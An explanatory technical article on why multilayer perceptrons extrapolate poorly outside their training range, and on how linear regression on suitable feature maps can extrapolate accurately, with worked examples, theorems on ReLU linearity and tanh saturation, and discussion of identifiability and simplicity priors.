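# Extrapolation beyond the training range: why multilayer perceptrons fail where linear regression on well-chosen features succeeds

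## Extrapolation, neural networks and linear regression on features

Extrapolation is the prediction of outputs for inputs outside the range of the data a model learned from. If an engineer has measured how far a beam bends under loads of up to 100 kilograms, predicting the bend at 300 kilograms is extrapolation, while predicting it at 60 is interpolation. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the basic type of neural network, can fit the data almost perfectly within their range and be badly wrong a short way outside it. Linear regression, a much older and simpler method, can stay accurate many times further out if someone first transforms the inputs so that their relation to the output is a straight line.

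### Inside and outside the data

When a model has a single numerical input, the training range is the interval that the training inputs cover, and a prediction for any input outside it is an extrapolation. In-range error is the error on new inputs inside that interval, and out-of-range error is the error on inputs outside it. The usual terms in machine-learning papers are "in-distribution" (ID) and "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

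With several inputs, the training range can be generalised in more than one way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, use the support of the training distribution, meaning the region where training examples can occur. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex region that contains every training point. In the plane, its outline is a rubber band stretched around the points. The two definitions can differ. If the data form a ring, the middle is inside the hull but outside the support. An older working definition, from Sarle (2002) in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, a guide for an internet discussion group, agrees with the support in this example. Sarle applies interpolation to cases with training cases nearby on most sides, and says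 that cases in a large hole in the data may require extrapolation, as cases far outside the data do. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) likewise links interpolation to regions where the training data are dense enough.

Under the hull definition, a model is almost always extrapolating when its inputs have hundreds of dimensions, as images do. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is some eleven trillion at d = 100. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that high-dimensional volume concentrates near the boundary, so nearly every point is an outlying one. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images, using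 random subsets of the internal features that ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes for ImageNet photographs. With 10 features, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images; with 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Since such classifiers work well, they concluded that position relative to the hull is a poor guide to accuracy.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometric result but disagreed that it shows networks extrapolate. He trained small image classifiers and compressed the 128 activities of their last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the hull. With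 sixteen numbers only about half did, so he could compare images inside the hull with those outside it. In most of the cases he tried, distance to the nearest training example predicted mistakes better than hull membership did. Both sides therefore think the hull is a poor guide to accuracy, and they disagree mainly about whether to call what an image classifier ordinarily does interpolation. When a target has one input and the test interval lies wholly beyond the training interval, prediction is extrapolation under all of these definitions.

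Whether an input lies outside the training range depends on the features used to represent it. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) reports that the same split into training and test ships can be out of support for one set of features and not for another. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. Replacing x with the pair (sin x, cos x) maps every real number to a point on a circle of radius one. Training inputs from −π to π already cover the whole circle, so an input of 8 has close neighbours among them. Taking logarithms does not have this effect. If the training inputs run from 1 to 2 and the test inputs from 2 to 10, their logarithms run from 0 to 0.69 and from 0.69 to 2.30, so the test interval is still outside the training interval.

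### The multilayer perceptron

An MLP with one hidden layer of m units computes

f(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset b and passes the result through σ, a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs plus a constant. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer of units into the next. Without σ, a network of any depth would be a linear function of its inputs.

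Three activation functions recur in the literature on extrapolation. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is max(0, z), which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, which gives a smoothed ReLU. The choice of activation function often makes little difference inside the training range but a large difference far from the data, because most units there operate in the tails of the function. A ReLU network, for example, extrapolates in straight lines.

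Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and measures the mean squared error over the n training examples,

L = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, recomputes the direction, and repeats this thousands of times. Each step also changes the network's predictions outside the training range, but those changes don't affect which step the algorithm takes, because only training inputs appear in L.

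The universal approximation theorem, whose first versions date from 1989, is the well-known explanation for the good fit inside the training range. For any continuous target on a closed and bounded region, some network with one hidden layer stays within any chosen tolerance of the target everywhere on the region, provided the layer is wide enough and the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. The network may depend on the region, and the theorem guarantees nothing outside it. *Failure of neural networks out of training bounds* (2020), a programming notebook, illustrates this with 50 sigmoid units (a sigmoid is an S-curve like tanh, running from 0 to 1) trained on y = x². The network follows the parabola closely within the training bounds and departs from it immediately beyond them. It would have to depart eventually in any case, because a sum of 50 bounded units is bounded,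 while x² grows without limit.

The theorem also guarantees only that a good network exists, not that gradient descent will find it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured how far training falls short. With one input, the graph of a ReLU network is a chain of straight segments. Against a target with constant second derivative f″, a chain of equal segments of width h cannot bring its largest error below f″h²/16. In 24 training runs, the largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times that floor. More data do help inside the training range. With the width fixed at twelve units and the target x², going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of usable bends in the curve hardly changed, from ten to twelve, so the improvement came mostly from placing the bends better.

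### Ordinary least squares on a feature map

Linear regression also predicts with a weighted sum, but someone decides beforehand what goes into it. A feature map φ turns the input into a list of numbers before any fitting takes place: x itself, perhaps, or x², log x, sin x. The model is

g(x) = β₀ + β₁φ₁(x) + … + βₖφₖ(x),

and ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients β that give the smallest sum of squared errors on the training data. No long descent is necessary. Write the features of each example as one row of a matrix Φ, with a column of ones for β₀, and the best coefficients are (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy, a unique answer unless some feature is a linear combination of the others.

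Linear regression is linear in its coefficients, but the fitted curve can be nonlinear in x if the features are. For example, fitting the parabola β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² is linear regression because each coefficient only multiplies a feature (1, x or x²).

If the inner weights w and b of an MLP are frozen, its hidden units become a feature map, and OLS could fit the outer weights. The two models differ in where their features come from. Gradient descent shapes an MLP's features to suit the training range, while in regression a person chooses the features and can draw on anything they know about the world beyond the data.

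Sometimes the target needs a transformation too. A label map ψ is an invertible function of the target; the regression fits ψ(y), and the prediction on the original scale is ψ⁻¹(g(x)). Take y = 3x² for positive x, and apply logarithms to both sides:

log y = log 3 + 2 log x.

The parabola y = 3x² becomes a straight line when log y is plotted against log x, with slope 2 and intercept log 3, or about 1.10 in natural logarithms. If the data run from x = 1 to x = 2 and contain no noise, OLS on the logarithms recovers the slope and intercept exactly. At x = 10 it predicts exp(1.10 + 2 × 2.30), which without rounding is 300, the correct value. On the original scale, the straight line through the two endpoints, y = 9x − 6, is never off by more than 0.75 between x = 1 and x = 2, but at x = 10 it gives 84, an error of 216.

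Linearising features make the target exactly linear everywhere, not just across the training range, though some also need a label map. More than one choice can work. The same parabola is linear in log x if the label is log y, and linear in x² with no label map. The two fits differ when the data are noisy, because least squares on log y penalises relative errors, while least squares on y penalises absolute errors. Aguilar and colleagues treat the feature map, the label map and the type of model as one joint choice, because log x is a good feature for a power law only if the model extrapolates linearly.

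To compare errors across targets of different sizes, the same researchers use a normalised error, the mean absolute error divided by the mean absolute value of the target:

100 × mean|ŷ − y| / mean|y|, in per cent.

A model that answers zero every time scores exactly 100%. An out-of-range error of 150% is therefore worse than no prediction.

### The experiments of 1992 and after

Papers on this subject tend to trace it to two 1992 publications, one by Barnard and Wessels and one by Haley and Soloway. Xu and colleagues cite both for the finding that MLPs fail to extrapolate simple polynomial functions. The citation fits Barnard and Wessels (1992), *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, only loosely, because that paper is about networks that sort cases into classes. Kramer and Leonard had reported anomalous behaviour from MLPs in a diagnosis application, and Barnard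 and Wessels blamed a mismatch between application and technique rather than the MLP. They argued that some applications need only interpolation while others also need extrapolation, and their simulations showed MLPs performing satisfactorily on tasks that suited them, which is close to a defence of the method. Haley and Soloway's conference paper, *Extrapolation limitations of multilayer feedforward neural networks*, is the likelier source of the polynomial result.

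Ten years later, the practical lesson was common advice. Sarle told readers that extrapolation is much more reliable in linear models than in flexible nonlinear ones, though still far less safe than interpolation. In the same year, Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, trained MLPs on the identity function, y = x, and found that how the input was represented markedly affected extrapolation. This was an early sign that features matter even when the network stays the same.

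*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) returned to the identity function, with a starker result. It trained various MLPs, 100 models for each reported value, to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, then tested them from −20 to 20. The error rose steeply on both sides of the training range. Many of these networks could in principle have represented the identity exactly, so lack of capacity does not explain the failure. OLS would need only two data points to learn the function. Yet Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate linear targets well when the training data cover enough directions, so even for such a simple target the outcome depends on the activation function and on how the training goes.

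### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Proofs show what must happen under stated assumptions, which may differ from practice. The main theorem of Xu and colleagues applies to infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitesimal steps, so experiments are needed to show that ordinary networks behave similarly.

Controlled experiments on invented targets are the best way to isolate a cause, because the experimenter can change the features while keeping the network, the data and the training fixed. But the experimenter also wrote the target and so already knows the right features. Finding out how often a scientist would guess them requires measurements and simulations of real systems, where the data are noisy and luck can decide a comparison. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) compared regression on fixed features with an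 MLP on five physical targets, training on one side of a transition and testing on the other. Regression had the lower error on four. The MLP did better on the fifth, a fluid heated from below, but this is weak evidence that it extrapolates well, because its tanh units level off away from the data and the true profile happened to be nearly flat there too.

Training on enormous amounts of other data might let large pretrained models extrapolate without a hand-picked feature, but it is hard to know what those data contained. A model that continues a sine wave correctly may have inferred the period from the examples it was given, or its training data may have included many sine waves.

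## Why the training data cannot choose the continuation

Adding the term r·max(0, x − b) to a function, where b is the upper end of the training range, does not change how well the function fits the training data, because the term is zero at every training input. Beyond b, the new function differs from the old one by r(x − b), and r can be any number. Any fit therefore has infinitely many continuations, all with the same training error. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) calls extrapolation an ill-posed problem for this reason.

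The added term is a single ReLU unit, so an MLP can contain it. Linear regression could also include it, as the feature max(0, x − b), but that feature's column in the matrix Φ would contain only zeros, so least squares could not determine its coefficient. Regression gives a definite answer beyond b only because the person who chose the features left this one out, which amounts to assuming that r is zero.

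### Two pairs of functions that agree on the data

A sudden bend at the exact edge of the data looks contrived, but smooth and familiar functions can part company too. Aguilar and colleagues call two functions observationally equivalent when their root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is no more than a small tolerance ε. One of their pairs consists of sine and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

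x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!,

which keeps the first five terms of the infinite series for sine. Between −π and π the two differ most at the ends, by about 0.007, and their root-mean-square difference is 0.0016. The first term that the polynomial omits is x¹¹/11!. It is tiny for small x, but tripling x multiplies it by 3¹¹, or 177,147. At 3π sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796.

The other pair is x² and 4^(x−1), with a training range from 1 to 2. These functions are equal at both ends of the range and at most about 0.26 apart in between. At x = 10 they give 100 and 262,144.

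| Input | Position | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | **sin x** | **Taylor polynomial** |
| π/2 | inside | 1 | 1.000004 |
| π | edge | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2π | outside | 0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | outside | 0 | 796 |
| | | **x²** | **4^(x−1)** |
| 1.5 | inside | 2.25 | 2 |
| 2 | edge | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | outside | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | outside | 100 | 262,144 |

The same choice arises in OLS. Suppose the data are the two end points, y = 1 at x = 1 and y = 4 at x = 2. Regressing log y on log x gives x² and predicts 100 at x = 10. Regressing log y on x gives 4^(x−1) and predicts 262,144. Regressing y on x gives the line 3x − 2 and predicts 28. All three fit both points perfectly, so the predictions differ only because of the feature map and the label map. More points in between would help tell these functions apart if they were precise enough.

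### A ceiling on every test

Aguilar and colleagues answer that question in their Proposition 1. Suppose the truth is one of two known functions whose root-mean-square difference on the training range is at most ε. Someone draws n inputs from the range and records the outputs, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. A test is any rule that takes these data and names one of the two functions. Comparing training errors is such a rule, and so is comparing errors on held-out data from the same range. Every test has two success probabilities, one for each function that might be true, and the smaller of them is at most

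Φ(t/2), where t = √n·ε/σ.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The ratio t compares the gap between the functions, ε, with the noise that remains after averaging n observations, σ/√n.

The smaller of the two success probabilities is at most their average, so it is enough to bound the average. For fixed inputs, the n outputs form a point in n-dimensional space, and the noise scatters that point equally in all directions around one of two centres, one for each function. The best rule picks the nearer centre. If the centres are a distance S apart, this rule fails only when the noise moves the point more than S/2 towards the other centre, so it succeeds with probability Φ(S/(2σ)). The inputs are random, so S varies between datasets, but the average of S² is at most nε². As a function of S², the success probability is concave, meaning that it rises ever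 more slowly, so its average is at most its value at the average of S². That value is at most Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)).

With n = 200, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071, t is about 2.01 and the ceiling is 0.842. Any rule will therefore be wrong at least 16% of the time for one of the two functions. With 50 observations the ceiling would fall to 0.69, and with 800 it would rise to 0.98. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the technique is classical in statistics. Their contribution is to apply it to the choice of a continuation and to calculate the ceiling exactly instead of using the usual looser inequality, which for these numbers would give only the trivial ceiling of 1.

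The same formula shows that noise makes sine and its Taylor polynomial hard to tell apart. With 128 observations between −π and π and a noise level of 0.1, t is 0.18 and the ceiling is 54%, barely better than a coin toss. Raising the ceiling to 95% would take about 42,000 observations.

### When the noise is too small for the ceiling to matter

If t is large, the ceiling is so close to 1 that it constrains nothing. Aguilar and colleagues say this is true of several of their own experiments. Their experiment with sine and the Taylor polynomial has no noise, so in principle one exact observation near π would distinguish the two functions. For x² and 4^(x−1), they used 150 observations with a noise level of 0.2. The root-mean-square gap is about 0.19, which makes t about 11.5. To bring the ceiling down to 60%, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 4.5, more than the function's entire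 rise from 1 to 4. The MLPs in both experiments still extrapolated badly, so Proposition 1 can't explain those failures.

Some of the ambiguity remains however much precise data we collect. If two functions are equal on the training range, ε and t are both zero, and the ceiling is one half for every n and σ. The bend at b is an example. McCormick (2026) makes the corresponding point about scientific explanations in *Position*. If two mechanisms are both compatible with what a given kind of observation can reveal, more observations of that kind will never settle a question on which they disagree, though new conditions or measurements might.

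The other difficulty is that Proposition 1 compares two functions that someone has already written down, while a learning algorithm searches a large family of functions, many of which fit almost equally well. Statisticians call the models whose loss lies within a small margin of the best the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. An algorithm that minimises training error can stop at any member of this set.

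McCormick simulated Mendel's pea experiments and trained 60 MLPs from different random starts, all on the offspring of round yellow parents. He then had them predict the offspring of a new cross, round yellow with wrinkled green. Even among the networks whose test loss was within 0.01 of the best, a network's four predicted probabilities differed from the group's mean by a total of 0.095 on average. This figure fell to 0.029 when he added labelled data from more crosses, including the new one. The disagreement is modest, since the figure would be 1.5 if the networks were each certain of one outcome and split evenly among the four, but these networks shared one architecture and one training set.

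Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between models, does not solve the problem. It fits each candidate on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts held out. Aguilar and colleagues used it on 200 observations of sine between −π and 0, with noise of 0.01, to choose among four regressions: on sine and cosine, on powers of x up to the seventh, on powers up to the ninth, and on x alone. In 300 trials, it chose sine and cosine 244 times (81.3%) and one of the two polynomials the other 56 times. The success rate stayed near 80% at noise levels from 0.001 to 1.

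Whether the ceiling constrains this experiment depends on which functions one compares, although they count it, too, among those the ceiling does not constrain. On an interval of this length, some polynomial of degree 7 stays within 0.00001 of sine, a thousandth of the noise. For that polynomial and sine, t is about 0.01 and the ceiling is almost one half. Cross-validation does better than that on sine because the regression on sine and cosine has fewer coefficients for the noise to disturb. If the true function had been the polynomial, the observations would have been almost identical, and cross-validation would have chosen sine and cosine about as often, this time wrongly. The 81% thus reflects a preference for fewer coefficients, which happened to suit the target. Validating on points just outside the training range can help distinguish the candidates because they differ there.

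### What smoothness can add

The difficulty may arise only because the set of allowed functions is too large. Requiring smoothness excludes the sharp bend at b. A strong version of this requirement admits only analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series around every point. By the identity theorem, two analytic functions that agree on an interval must agree everywhere on a connected domain that contains it. *ANGLE* (2026), a paper on predicting angles, uses this theorem to justify extrapolating beyond the training inputs.

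However, the theorem applies only to functions that agree exactly. Sine and its Taylor polynomial are both analytic on the whole real line, but their difference of 0.0016 inside the range lets them diverge outside it. Small differences inside the range can grow very fast. For example, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 never exceeds 1 in absolute value between −1 and 1, but it equals 262,087 at x = 2. Adding a thousandth of it to a model trained on that interval changes the predictions by at most 0.001 inside the interval and by about 262 at x = 2.

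*Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) shows how far smoothness still allows extrapolation. With one input and a training range from −1 to 1, it considers functions that remain differentiable when x takes complex values inside an ellipse around the range. A number ρ measures the size of the ellipse, and a larger ellipse means a smoother function. Polynomials of degree n can then approximate the function out to x = ω, with an error that shrinks roughly like n(ζ/ρ)ⁿ, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1), as long as ζ is less than ρ. This limit on ω can be close to the training range. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth at every real x but becomes infinite at the imaginary number i, which limits ρ to 1 + √2, so the guarantee ends at x = √2, or about 1.41.

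The same polynomials can multiply errors in the data by as much as nζⁿ. Keeping the degree low controls this but makes convergence much slower. Adcock and colleagues find that if a function of very many variables is smoother in some than in others, in a way they specify, it can be extrapolated stably to a box a fixed factor wider than the training range without slowing convergence. These guarantees assume that the function is differentiable, and no larger than a known bound, throughout a region that extends past the training range. A bound of 2 on the interval from −3π to 3π would exclude the Taylor polynomial and keep sine, but no observation between −π and π could confirm that the bound holds.

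### No Free Lunch and the preference for simplicity

The No Free Lunch theorems are the best-known argument that learning needs assumptions. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a plain version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Each input in a finite set has the label 0 or 1, and an algorithm sees the labels of some of them. Averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight, every algorithm mislabels exactly half of the unseen inputs, because any particular unseen input is labelled 0 in half of the labellings that match the training data and 1 in the other half.

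Lattimore and Hutter object to the equal weights because they would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks have a bias well suited to it.

Aguilar and colleagues accept this reply but argue that it leaves their own result untouched. No Free Lunch requires an unrestricted set of functions, so it no longer applies once smoothness or sparsity is assumed. Proposition 1 requires only two functions, and both can be as smooth as sine and its Taylor polynomial. Smoothness relates an unseen input to nearby data, but far outside the range there are no nearby data. Data from beyond the range would distinguish the two functions, but No Free Lunch would still apply to whatever inputs remained unseen.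 Their argument seems right for ordinary smoothness. The stronger conditions of Adcock and colleagues do restrict the continuation, but only by directly constraining the function outside the data.

Simplicity is a more promising tie-breaker. Lattimore and Hutter measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. They prove that if simpler labellings get more weight, some algorithm does better than chance, although they call this result extremely weak. They also show where the preference for simplicity fails, using the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled by its first digit. If the training data are a random half of the strings, the simplest rule that fits is very likely the correct one. If they are the first eight strings, so that the test requires extrapolation, every training label is 0, and the simplest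 rule, "always 0", is wrong on all eight of the others. With only sixteen strings, the complexities depend somewhat on the choice of programming language, but the effect persists in larger versions.

Dakhmouche and Gorji adapt the idea to functions of a real variable that have an explicit formula, such as polynomials, exponentials, sines and tanh networks. All of these satisfy polynomial differential equations, which set some polynomial in the function and its derivatives to zero. Their version of Occam's razor selects the function whose equation takes fewer bits to write down. They focus on the equation's order, meaning the highest derivative in it, and its algebraic form, up to the second degree. Sine satisfies y″ + y = 0, which has order two, so two starting values are enough to pick it out. The degree-9 Taylor polynomial satisfies y⁽¹⁰⁾ = 0, which has order ten and needs ten starting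 values. The rule therefore selects sine, as most people would.

They also prove a result about models whose components all satisfy one fixed linear differential equation. Regression on 1, sin x and cos x is such a model, because all three satisfy y‴ + y′ = 0. For any such model, there is a smooth function that matches the training data as closely as one likes but is arbitrarily far from everything the model can produce. The printed proof mistakenly bounds the size of the correction at each data point instead of the error that remains. The conclusion still holds, because one can add a tall, narrow bump to a smooth curve through the data, away from the data points, and no solution of the equation can fit it. But the bump can be between two training points or beyond them, and a sufficiently wide MLP could fit it. The result therefore applies to models with a fixed form, including linear regression,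 and does not show that networks extrapolate worse.

Their argument assumes a preference for simple equations, since they define better extrapolation as better extrapolation on simpler functions. Writing about such preferences in general, McCormick says that simplicity is an identifying assumption like any other, and that anyone who relies on it should state the criterion, the alternatives it excludes, and what evidence would count against the choice. Either x² or 4^(x−1) can come out as simpler, depending on how one writes their differential equations and counts the bits. The exponential satisfies y′ = (log 4)y, which has order one, while x² satisfies y‴ = 0, which has order three, so the exponential is simpler if we judge by order. But x² also satisfies xy′ = 2y, which has order one too and contains only whole numbers, whereas log 4 (about 1.386) has infinitely many decimal digits. If the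 data came from x² and we chose the exponential as simpler, the prediction at x = 10 would be too large by a factor of about 2,600.

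## What trained networks predict outside their data

Many functions fit the training data equally well but differ outside it, and a trained network gives only one prediction for each input. The activation function largely determines the shape of those predictions outside the training range. ReLU and GELU networks extrapolate in straight lines, while tanh and sigmoid networks level off. Training sets the slope of the line or the height of the plateau using only data from inside the training range.

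### The outermost piece of a ReLU network

In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU unit contributes a·max(0, wx + b) to the output. This term is zero on one side of x = −b/w and a straight line of slope aw on the other, so each unit adds one bend. The output of a network with m such units therefore has at most m + 1 straight pieces. Deeper ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, and with several inputs each piece covers a convex region of the input space.

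Inside the training range, short pieces can follow a curve closely. Suppose one piece joins the points on y = x² at x = p and x = q, a distance h apart. Its equation is y = (p + q)x − pq, and it lies above the parabola by

(x − p)(q − x).

This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, or f″h²/8, since the second derivative f″ of x² is 2. For other smooth targets, the gap is at most h²/8 times the largest value of |f″| on the piece. Halving the width of every piece therefore cuts the error to a quarter. In 23 of the 24 training runs by Rocha and colleagues, the largest error exceeded f″h²/8. In a separate example, a network with ten units fitted x² between −1 and 4 with a largest error of 0.270, whereas eleven equal pieces joined on the curve would have had a largest error of 0.052.

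Outside the training range, the outermost piece continues in a straight line. For example, sixteen line segments of equal width, with their endpoints on the curve, approximate x² between 1 and 2 with a maximum error of 0.001. The last segment has slope 3.94, so extending it to x = 10 gives 35.5, while the correct value is 100. Using 160 segments reduces the in-range error by a factor of a hundred but raises the prediction at x = 10 only to 35.95. As the segments get shorter, the last slope approaches 4, the slope of the parabola at x = 2, so the prediction approaches 36.

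*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width approaches a linear function along every direction, so it cannot continue a sine wave indefinitely. The proof uses only the activation function's behaviour at very large positive and negative values, so it also applies to functions that approach ReLU there, such as Swish, a smooth function similar to GELU.

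### How soon the predictions become straight

A network with finitely many pieces must have a last bend, but that bend could be a thousand times further out than the data. Xu and colleagues proved a more useful result, their Theorem 1, for networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scaling, and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps.

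Under these assumptions, each weight barely moves during training, but there are so many weights that the output can still change enough to fit the data. The network then behaves like a linear regression on a fixed, infinite set of features, each of which is the derivative of the output with respect to one weight at the start of training. For the unit a·max(0, wx + b), the derivative with respect to a is max(0, wx + b), and the derivative with respect to w is ax where wx + b > 0 and zero elsewhere.

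The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) multiplies each weight's derivative at x by its derivative at x′ and adds up the products. It measures how much a training step that changes the output at x′ also changes the output at x. After training on inputs x₁ to xₙ, the prediction is

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where the training outputs determine the coefficients α. This is the same function that a regression on the infinite feature set would produce if it fitted the data exactly with the smallest possible coefficients, measured by their sum of squares.

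Now move away from the origin in a fixed direction v, and let t be the distance travelled. Theorem 1 concerns the average slope over a further step of any length h,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h.

As t grows, this slope approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. For large t, the slope differs from that constant by at most C/t, where the factor C also depends on the data.

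The rate depends on how many units have yet to bend. With one input, and with w and b drawn from the same normal distribution, the share of units that bend beyond x = t is arctan(1/t)/π, or about 15% at t = 2, 3% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. The other units are straight beyond t, so only this share can still change the slope. A unit that switches on or off far out has a larger effect, because the features grow in proportion to t, but the share that switches between t and t + h falls roughly like h/t², so the total effect still vanishes.

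Counting linear pieces could not have given this result. An infinitely wide network has infinitely many bends, so it may have no last bend, and in a finite network the number of bends does not limit how far out the last one lies. Theorem 1 gives no value for the factor in front of 1/t, so it cannot be used to tell whether predictions become nearly straight at twice the training range or only at fifty times.

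Xu and colleagues measured how closely the predictions of trained ReLU networks follow straight lines outside the training data. They trained networks with two or four layers and between 64 and 512 units per layer on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value targets, in over 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network, they chose 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to about a hundred predictions along each one, from the boundary of the training data out to a further ten times the range. Their main text reports that R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was always above 0.99, but the appendix more carefully reports that this was true of more than 96% of the results.

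An R² of 0.99 is good evidence that the predictions follow a straight line overall, but weaker evidence that they do so near the start. Sampled evenly from 1 to 11, the parabola y = x² would score 0.956 and the square root 0.982, both below 0.99. But a line whose slope halves at x = 2, a tenth of the way along, would still score 0.997. The measurements therefore don't rule out a marked bend soon after the boundary, although Xu and colleagues conclude that the predictions become linear immediately along most directions.

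Extrapolating in a straight line is correct for some targets. In the same experiments, networks with suitable settings could extrapolate linear targets and the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin. They failed on the quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

### What fixes the slope

Theorem 1 does not determine the slope. The clearest results about the slope concern networks that fit the data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Practitioners often push networks toward such solutions with weight decay, which adds a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss.

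Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, studied networks with one input, one hidden ReLU layer and a separate linear term whose size isn't penalized. The minimal total weight needed to produce a curve then depends only on the total change in its slope, counting increases and decreases alike. A bend beyond the last data point would add to this total without improving the fit, so a network with minimal total weight has none there. Hanin proved that every network that fits the data with minimal total weight extends the line through the last two data points to the right and the line through the first two to the left.

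The prediction far to the right thus depends on only the last two observations, which makes it sensitive to noise. If these points are 0.1 apart and each has independent noise with standard deviation 0.01, the slope has a standard deviation of 0.14. Eight units further on, the prediction has a standard deviation of 1.1. Closer spacing increases this if the network still fits every point exactly.

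An ordinary MLP has no free linear term. For that case, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, found that the smallest weight cost of a curve f is

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change in slope, and the second quantity is the sum of the slopes at the two far ends. A straight line with slope 1 never changes slope but still has a penalty of 2, because the network needs one unit for each half of the line.

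The second quantity can make the outer slopes differ from the slopes at the edges of the data. Suppose a network fits many closely spaced points on x² between 1 and 2, where the slope rises from 2 to 4. If the network keeps these slopes outside the range, the total change in slope is 2 and the outer slopes sum to 6, so the larger quantity is 6. Reducing the outer slopes by a combined amount s raises the first quantity to 2 + s and lowers the second to 6 − s. The larger quantity reaches its minimum of 4 when the two are equal, at s = 2. Any division of this reduction between the two ends gives the same minimum, so the slope on the right can be anything from 2 to 4. The prediction at x = 10 can then be anything from 20 to 36, and the data do not determine which.

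Neither result shows that gradient descent finds a network of minimal weight. Hanin calls that claim plausible but by no means obvious, and cites related work in which random noise added to the labels during training favours the same set of networks. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units on ten points, with a very small penalty on the weights. Both reached the minimum of the training objective but learned different curves.

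Slopes like these come from training, because the same architecture can also produce a function that is flat outside the data. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, proved that for any finite set of points with different inputs, some ReLU network passes through all of them and is constant beyond them on both sides. With one hidden layer, an extra bend at the last point is enough to cancel the slope beyond it.

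They also showed that a suitable ReLU network has an extrapolation error of at most L times the distance from the training region, plus its small in-range error, where L is the steepest slope of the target anywhere. Calculating this limit requires knowing how steep the target gets outside the data, and the guarantee can still be weak. For x² between 1 and 10, the slope reaches 20. At x = 10, eight units past the training range, the error limit is therefore 160, which is larger than the correct value of 100.

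### Tanh and sigmoid networks level off

Saturation is the flattening of a model's output towards a constant as the input moves away from the data. It follows from the shape of tanh, since tanh z is within 2e^(−2|z|) of its limit, 1 or −1, for any z. In a network with one input x and one hidden layer, every hidden unit with a nonzero input weight w therefore approaches 1 or −1 as x grows. Far to the right, the output approaches a constant c plus the sum of the outer weights a, each multiplied by the sign of its unit's w. Far to the left, these signs reverse, so the two plateaus generally have different heights. The output approaches each plateau exponentially, at a rate eventually determined by the unit with the smallest nonzero |w|.

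In a deeper network, the second layer's inputs approach constants, so its outputs do too, and so on up to the last layer. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the activation function cannot enlarge the remaining differences. The same argument applies to sigmoid units, whose outputs approach 0 or 1 and differ from that limit by at most e^(−|z|). The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4.

The result gives little information about where the flattening begins. Dakhmouche and Gorji state informally that the output converges exponentially to a constant as the input approaches the border of the training domain. But their proof covers only inputs going to plus or minus infinity, and its constants depend on the trained weights. A unit computing tanh(0.1x) outputs 0.20 at x = 2 and 0.76 at x = 10, and doesn't come within 0.005 of its limit until about x = 30. If the training range ends at x = 2, the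 output of a network with such units can keep rising well beyond x = 10.

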